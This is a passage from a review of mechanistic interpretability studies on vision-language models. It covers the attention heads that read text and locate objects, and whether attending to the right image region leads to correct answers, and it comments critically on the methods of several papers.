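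Copying only the binding heads' outputs also moved the attention of the published Gaze Heads to the source's panel in 81.2% of cases. On this task, their attention follows a choice made earlier in the prompt. Redirecting it can still change the answer, because this overrides the earlier choice at the point where the model reads the image.

### Enough to answer, but not needed

The blocking experiments showed that the 32 heads are sufficient to read the letter but not necessary, because the text tokens just before the colon can read it too. The published top 100 heads are also sufficient. When only those heads and the name of the shape could attend to the image, the model gave the right letter in 97.4% of cases, compared with 95.1% when the 32 heads replaced the top 100. When only the name of the shape could attend to the image, the model was right in 5.3% of cases, so the letter must have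 come through the heads at the colon.

To check whether other heads at the colon take over, the researchers blocked the 32 heads from the image and repeated the query search over all the heads. The sets it found moved the answer in at most 5.6% of new cases, so the backup is the earlier reading, not a second group of heads at the colon.

Redundancy also affects which heads a search can find. Gandikota and colleagues tried ranking heads by one effect, how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell when they blocked each head from the image. The ranking wasn't useful. Blocking up to 256 of the top-ranked heads together lost the model at most 2.5% of its answers, and copying the queries of the highest-ranked heads never moved the answer to the source's panel. Heads "chosen by effect" can therefore differ greatly depending on which effect the researcher measures.

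Whether the heads are necessary also depends on the size of the model, even when they do the same job. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the same search picked 16 heads, and blocking them from the image left only 25.5% of answers correct. In the 32B model, the equivalent test with 64 heads left every answer correct. Similarly, blocking the relay heads ruined most answers in the 2B and 8B models but none in the 32B model.

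### Heads for letters or heads for looking?

Copying the queries of the 32 heads also moves the answer on other layouts, though not equally well on other content. When shapes were scattered over a blank canvas without panels, it moved the answer to the source's location in 90.0% of cases, more often than on the original strips.

With three-letter words instead of single letters, the heads carried little more than the first letter. When the model had to give the whole word, copying the image values produced the source's word in 1.4% of cases and only its first letter in another 15.8%.

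Drawings gave a similar result. The researchers put a small picture in each shape and asked what was inside the circle. Copying the outputs of the original 32 heads made the model name the source's object in 9.8% of cases. A new search on this task found a set of 32 heads, 14 of them from the original set, and copying the outputs of this new set raised the rate to 86.1%.

The small set may therefore outperform the published one only at reading letters. Comics also require a model to recognise objects, colours and moods, so a search based on comics should favour a broader range of heads. Testing both sets on the drawings would show whether the advantage of patching extends beyond text.

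The comparison also covers only one model, and the two teams are closely related, since Gandikota and Bau co-wrote both papers. Gandikota and colleagues tested five VLMs from other families, but only with experiments that required no search for heads. They found signs of a similar sequence of steps, but the results don't show whether heads chosen by attention overlap with those chosen by patching in those models.

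### Effective heads that look away

In other models, some heads with a large effect do not attend to the relevant object. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) found heads by patching, then inspected their attention maps. They studied BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B. BLIP, an older VLM, uses cross-attention, in which text tokens supply the queries and image patches supply the keys and values. LLaVA's language backbone uses self-attention, in which image and text tokens share the same attention layers.

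The researchers paired photographs that differ mainly in one respect, such as a puppy on grass and a goat on grass, and asked the model to choose between the two animals. They then copied activations from the puppy run into the goat run, one head at a time, and measured how much the score for "puppy" rose relative to "goat". In a second version, they kept the same photograph and changed the answer options.

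A head counted as universal if its effect was consistently more than two standard deviations above the average across three datasets. One dataset covered subjects, actions and objects, another covered the states of objects, and the third covered facial expressions. A universal head was called "multimodal" if it met this standard both when the image changed and when the text changed.

BLIP had three universal heads with different attention patterns:

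- A multimodal head in layer 3 attended to the object named in the text. For questions about emotions, it attended to the mouth.
- A head in layer 5, which mattered when the image changed, usually attended away from the object and toward uninformative patches with very high weights, much like attention sinks.
- A head in layer 0, which mattered only when the text changed, reduced the weight on such patches and spread its attention evenly over the rest.

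A gaze score would probably select the first head and rank the second near the bottom, although both had large effects. A head that puts little attention on the object may still affect the answer, and its attention map reveals little about what it contributes.

In LLaVA, all the universal multimodal heads spread their attention evenly, like the BLIP head in layer 0. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that cross-attention heads connect words to image regions and that self-attention heads do not. I think this conclusion is too broad, because it rests on the maps of the multimodal heads. Another 12 universal heads in LLaVA mattered only when the image changed, and gaze-like heads seem more likely to be among those. Kang and colleagues found heads in the same model whose maps locate named objects. Qwen3-VL also uses self-attention, and its gaze-like heads strongly affect the answer.

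### Heads that help to locate an object

Drawing a box around an object requires its location, so one might expect gaze-like heads to matter most there. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, ranked heads by their effect on this task in two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and in InternVL-3.5-8B. They used 50 photographs and, for each, a copy in which another model had erased the object and filled in the background. They copied one head's activations at the prompt tokens from the original run into the run without the object and calculated the mediation fraction:

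MF = (P_erased − P_patched) / (P_erased − P_original)

P is the perplexity of the correct answer, which rises as the model assigns that answer a lower probability. If P is 10 without the object, 2 with it and 6 after the patch, the patch closes half the gap and the head's MF is 0.5. A negative MF means that the patch makes the correct answer even less likely.

Most heads scored close to zero, and the few with high scores were mainly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL. The researchers repeated the ranking for what they call classification, a yes-or-no question about whether the object was present. The top ten heads for the two tasks shared only two heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL, and the researchers describe the sets as largely distinct. But the tasks have much more in common than the top ten suggest, because the top 50 shared 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where two random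 sets of 50 would share two or three.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero, a few at a time. This reduced the accuracy of the boxes much more than removing the same number of heads with an MF near zero. The larger drop shows that the ranking found heads that matter to the intact model, but the control heads probably came mostly from other layers, which could account for part of the difference.

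Removing the classification heads also made the boxes much less accurate. The researchers infer that the model first identifies an object and then determines its extent. But some of the lost accuracy could come from removing heads the two tasks share. Removing only the classification heads that rank low for localization would be a better test of the proposed order.

The study didn't use attention maps to choose heads, so it doesn't show whether the localization heads are gaze-like. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two heads that Kang and colleagues singled out for their accurate maps are in layer 14, and the effects were largest in layers 11 to 16. But those layers contain 192 heads, so this is only weak evidence that the two methods found the same ones. Anyone with both rankings could count the shared heads, as Gandikota and colleagues did for Qwen3-VL.

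### Heads chosen by what they write

Heads that read text in images are often called OCR heads, after optical character recognition. Baek and colleagues described such heads in VLMs in 2025. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, looked for them by a third criterion, the content of a head's output. They printed random English words on photographs and asked four VLMs to transcribe them. For each head, they calculated

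score = average over images of the probability of the printed word in softmax(W_U · norm(Wₒh))

Here h is the head's mix of value vectors at the final token, and Wₒ is its output matrix. W_U contains a learned vector for each possible next token, and norm is the model's final normalisation. The score is the probability the model would give the printed word if it predicted the next token from this head's output alone.

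The highest-scoring heads were in late layers. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the top 10% of heads with their averages, transcription failed completely in all four models. Removing the same number of randomly chosen late-layer heads did less damage.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, 10% is about 115 heads. This result is compatible with the finding that the same model can read a letter without its 32 main reading heads, because Feucht and colleagues used a larger intervention. They removed the heads' entire output at every token, which could also have cut the route through earlier text tokens. The letter experiment blocked a smaller set of heads from attending to the image, and only at the colon.

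The OCR heads were also gaze-like. The two with the highest scores in Qwen3-VL-2B attended to a subtitle when the task was to transcribe text, to a mouse when the question was which animal was in the picture, and to a lifesaver when the question was about its colour.

The researchers then redirected the top 10% of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to parts of a text-free picture. The model produced "feathers" when the heads were directed at a bird's wing and "branch" when they were directed at a branch. These are individual examples, but they suggest that the heads carry the meaning of an image token, not just written words. They also show why naming a head after the task used to find it can describe its function too narrowly.

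To find out what the heads would write about any token without redirecting them each time, Feucht and colleagues added up the products of the heads' output and value matrices:

L = Σ WₒWᵥ

Multiplying an image token by L approximates the heads' combined output if all their attention were on that token. The researchers converted the result into word probabilities and checked whether the image tokens with a high probability for an object's name lay on the object. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the average overlap between these tokens and the object's outline was only 0.190, compared with 0.161 without L and 0.167 with L built from random heads.

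They suggest that some image tokens store information about the whole picture, as high-norm tokens do in some image encoders. If so, a head could get the word for an object from a token elsewhere in the image. A search based on attention to the object would miss that head, even though its output includes the word for the object.

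## If the model attends to the right region, does it answer correctly?

VLMs often attend to the part of an image that contains the answer and still get the answer wrong. With documents and other images of text, their average attention to the evidence is nearly as high for wrong answers as for right ones. In visual puzzles, attention to the correct option correlates with success, but only moderately.

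### Right region, wrong answer

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether VLMs fail because they miss the evidence or because they don't use it. They took questions about text in images from four public collections, which include street scenes, scanned documents, receipts and infographics. People had drawn a box around the evidence for each question.

The researchers tested two sizes each of LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, averaging attention over all heads in each layer and comparing patches inside the box with patches outside it. In the deeper layers, the evidence got much more attention than the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong. In one example, the deep layers attended to the right place, but the answer wrongly linked "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two terms often occur together in training text.

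The researchers show the comparison between right and wrong answers as curves and give no figure for the gap. Across all questions, maps from each model's best layers scored a random evidence patch higher than a random other patch 79% to 85% of the time, where chance is 50%. Calculating this percentage separately for right and wrong answers would put a number on the gap.

A high mean for wrong answers can also include some in which the model didn't favour the evidence. Suppose the evidence gets three times the average attention in 80% of wrong answers and only the average amount in the other 20%. The mean is then 2.6 times the average, which looks close on a graph to the 3 that right answers might have, even though the model didn't favour the evidence in a fifth of the errors.

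To help the models use the evidence, Liu and colleagues darkened the rest of the image and asked the question again. They smoothed the attention map from the best layers, then multiplied each pixel's brightness by 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is near 1 in the most attended areas and near 0 in the least attended. The table shows how often the answer matched the reference exactly.

| Model | Original image | Evidence highlighted | Source of the attention map |
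|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.5% | 49.6% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 49.4% | 54.1% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4% | 78.4% | Same model |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3% | 75.8% | Same model |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.6% | 61.2% | Same model |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3% | 75.3% | Same model |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3% | 83.2% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 79.3% | 82.9% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |

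Highlighting the evidence raised accuracy by an average of 5.67 points. The largest gain, in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, came from another model's map, so it doesn't show that LLaVA-NeXT had itself attended to the evidence. The four models that used their own maps gained about 5.5 points. Their errors fell by a net 11% to 21%, so most remained even with the evidence highlighted.

Some of the gain may come from the prompt, which changed along with the image. The new prompt told the models to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. Since the right answers are usually words in the picture, that instruction alone could raise the number of exact matches. A separate instruction to focus on the relevant evidence changed scores by less than a point, but that instruction didn't restrict the models to words in the picture. Running the new prompt with the original image, and again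 with a randomly placed highlight, would show how much the highlighted region contributes.

### Reading a page of text

Some systems turn long texts into images because a VLM can then process them with fewer tokens. In *Magnifying What Matters*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined attention in this setting using HotpotQA questions, which usually require facts from more than one passage. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Glyph, a version of the GLM model trained further on rendered text.

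In roughly the first half of the layers, evidence patches got no more attention than other patches. From the middle layers on, they got much more, and attention to them rose similarly for right and wrong answers. Zeng and colleagues describe attention as "largely decoupled from answer correctness". However, they also report that wrong answers went with somewhat less attention to the evidence, most visibly in GLM and Glyph.

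They then drew the true evidence at 1.5 times the normal font size and asked Qwen3-VL-8B the same 1,000 questions again.

| | Right with enlarged evidence | Wrong with enlarged evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the plain page | 260 | 55 |
| Wrong on the plain page | 219 | 466 |

Enlarging selected passages raised accuracy from 31.5% to 47.9%. It corrected 32% of the 685 answers that were wrong at first. The paper gives this figure as 21.9%, but that is the share of all questions. Enlarging the passages also made 17% of the initially right answers wrong, so some answers may change simply because the page looks different. Enlarging random passages would show how many.

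Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model has more trouble using the evidence than finding it. But larger letters also cover more patches, so the encoder can represent them in more detail, and there are more evidence tokens to attend to. The model may therefore have gotten some of the recovered answers wrong at first because it couldn't read the words well enough. The 466 questions it still got wrong need another explanation, such as a failure to combine two facts.

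### Is a focused map a sign of a reliable answer?

In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), Mann, Xia and colleagues tested whether a model is more likely to be right when its attention is concentrated. They used 3,090 questions, mostly about counting, spatial relations and whether an object is present, and three VLMs: LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each answer, they measured how many separate clusters the attention formed and how widely it spread.

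Neither the number of clusters nor the spread predicted whether the answer was right. Their correlations with correctness were 0.001 and −0.012, and both confidence intervals stayed within 0.05 of zero. Agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question predicted correctness much better, with a correlation of 0.429.

In one failure, PaliGemma was given a photograph of a dog on a surfboard and asked whether the dog was wearing a collar. The dog's red collar was clearly visible. The model's attention formed a single cluster and was more concentrated than in about 85% of cases, but it answered "No", with a probability of 54.6%.

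The researchers also converted the model's internal state after each layer into word probabilities. The probability of "Yes" rose in the first ten layers, then fell by layer 14. They take this to mean that the model had the right evidence but failed to connect it with the word "collar". The early rise could also happen with any yes-or-no question, whatever the image contains. Running the same photograph with the collar edited out would test this. If "Yes" rose just as much, the rise would not be evidence that the model had detected the collar.

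Both measures ignore location, so a map that centres tightly on the surfboard would score as well as one that centres tightly on the collar. The best shape for the map also depends on the question. Attention should form several clusters when a model counts people, but it may spread out when the model judges whether the day is rainy. Mixing such questions can hide a relationship that exists within one type.

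The study's other results suggest that attention does contain some information about correctness:

- When the researchers kept only the heads that contributed most to the answer, the best R² was 0.08 in PaliGemma and below 0.01 in the other two models. They treat all three values as near zero, but an R² of 0.08 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28.
- A classifier that received LLaVA's full maps from all 32 layers, including the position of every weight, could tell right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.725. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would rank the right one higher 72.5% of the time. It may have partly learned to recognise easy types of question from their maps.

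Mann and colleagues also inspected individual cases. In 15% of the failures they examined, the attention map was concentrated on the relevant objects. For example, one model attended only to a chair but answered that there was no chair. In 22% of correct answers, attention was scattered. The 15% figure suggests that models sometimes answer incorrectly even with ideal attention, but that such cases are a minority of failures, at least by the study's strict standard.

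### When attention goes with success

Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Mind's Eye*, found a clearer relationship in multiple-choice puzzles such as mental rotation and paper folding. People solved about 80% of these puzzles, and the best models solved fewer than 50%. For 200 puzzles, the researchers measured how much attention fell on the correct option while the model wrote out its reasoning. The correlation with success was 0.34, or 0.41 after correcting for attention sinks. The higher value accounts for only about 17% of the variation.

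When the model answered correctly, the correct option got more attention than the other options (0.24 against 0.16). When it answered incorrectly, the correct option and the others got about equal attention (0.18 against 0.17), and the option it chose didn't get significantly more than the correct one.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that models can find the relevant option but can't reason about it reliably, and that attending to it is necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer. I don't think their figures show that models find the relevant option when they answer wrongly, because a model that divides its attention about equally among the options hasn't found the right one. A correlation also can't show that attention is necessary, since the model might attend to an option because it has already solved the puzzle.

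The type of task may explain why these results differ from those on documents. A question about the total on a receipt specifies what to look for, so the model can find the right line before it has read the number. In a puzzle, the right region is the answer itself, so the model has to make some progress on the puzzle before it can favour that region. We should therefore expect attention to the right region to be more strongly linked to correct answers in the puzzle, even if attention works the same way in both tasks.

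### Expecting four legs

A model can also have the right information about an image and still give the answer it would give without the image. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all released in 2025.

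The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version instead. For animals' legs, accuracy was only 2.12%. Instructing the models to ignore prior knowledge and rely on the image raised overall accuracy by less than two points. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of answers matching the familiar version to 35.12%.

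The attention weights of these commercial models aren't public, so the main experiment can't show where they attended. Vo and colleagues also report that VLMs can attend to the correct regions and still answer wrongly. To find out whether the visual information reaches the language model, they studied LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model whose language backbone has half a billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers on its internal activations to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, and did the same with drawings of four or five rectangles. Chance accuracy on both tasks is 50%.

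| Source of the answer | Legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the vision encoder's output | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Classifier on the last language-model layer | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The model itself | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The model answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg, but the language model overrides this visual information with memorized knowledge.

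The result for legs may be flawed because an image generator made the five-legged animals by editing pictures of normal ones, so a classifier might detect traces of the editing instead of counting legs. The rectangles avoid this problem, and the classifiers did far better than the model there too. The model got a third of the rectangle counts wrong even though nobody has a strong expectation about the number of rectangles in a drawing, so memorized knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The model also seems to be poor at turning information it has into a number.

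### One head among many

Most of this evidence comes from averages over heads. Liu and colleagues averaged all the heads in a layer, as did Zeng and colleagues when they compared right and wrong answers. For their main measures, Mann and colleagues averaged over both heads and answer tokens.

Attention averaged across heads can stay high even when the head that matters doesn't attend to the evidence. Suppose a layer has 32 heads, of which 31 put 10% of their attention on the evidence and one puts 60% there. The average is 11.6%. If that one head stops attending to the evidence altogether, the average falls only to 9.7%. If the answer depends on that head, the model would fail because the head missed the evidence, but the average would be almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

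Zeng and colleagues map how well each head finds the evidence, and the heads that do this best are mostly in the upper half of the network. Comparing each of these heads between right and wrong answers would show whether any of them miss the evidence when the model answers wrongly. Qwen3-VL-8B would be a good model to start with, because Gandikota and Bau have already identified 100 heads in it that follow the question.

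### Four explanations for a wrong answer

Suppose that the comparison finds heads that attend to the right region even when the answer is wrong. It would be a mistake to conclude that their attention has no effect. Redirecting such heads can change which comic panel a model describes, so their attention can clearly matter. In a given wrong answer, there are at least four possibilities:

- The model doesn't use what these heads read.
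- The value vectors contain too little of the needed detail, such as the exact digits of a price.
- The heads supply the right evidence, but a prior expectation outweighs it.
- The evidence arrives, but a later step fails, such as combining two facts.

When the model answers wrongly, accuracy can't show whether attending to the right region had no effect or was outweighed, but a change in the margin (the correct answer's score minus that of the answer given) can. Suppose an image shows five legs where the model expects four. If that expectation adds 5 points to "four" and the heads' evidence adds 3 to "five", the margin is −2 and the model answers "four". Blocking the heads from attending to the extra leg would leave the answer the same but lower the margin to −5, which shows that the attention had added 3 points to the correct answer.

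Three interventions on the same wrongly answered questions could separate the explanations. The first would block the heads' attention to the evidence. The second would leave the attention alone and copy in values from a clearer version of the image. The third would keep the visual evidence the same but remove the reason to expect a different answer, for example by replacing five legs with five plain bars.

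| Explanation | Block attention to the evidence | Copy in clearer values | Remove the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model doesn't use these heads | Margin stays the same | Margin stays the same | Doesn't test this |
| Values lack detail | Margin hardly changes | Answer becomes right | Answer remains unreliable |
| Expectation outweighs evidence | Margin falls | Margin may rise a little | Answer becomes right |
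| Later step fails | Margin may fall | Answer usually stays wrong | Answer usually stays wrong |

The predictions assume that the researcher has also blocked any redundant route to the same evidence.

The existing experiments are rough versions of these three. Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches that received the most attention, which lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is causally necessary, but masking hides those patches from every head, so the result shows only that the models' accuracy depends on that part of the image. Enlarging the evidence gives the heads clearer values but can also change where they attend. Removing the background weakens the bias toward a normal animal or logo, but it also removes other things that compete for attention.
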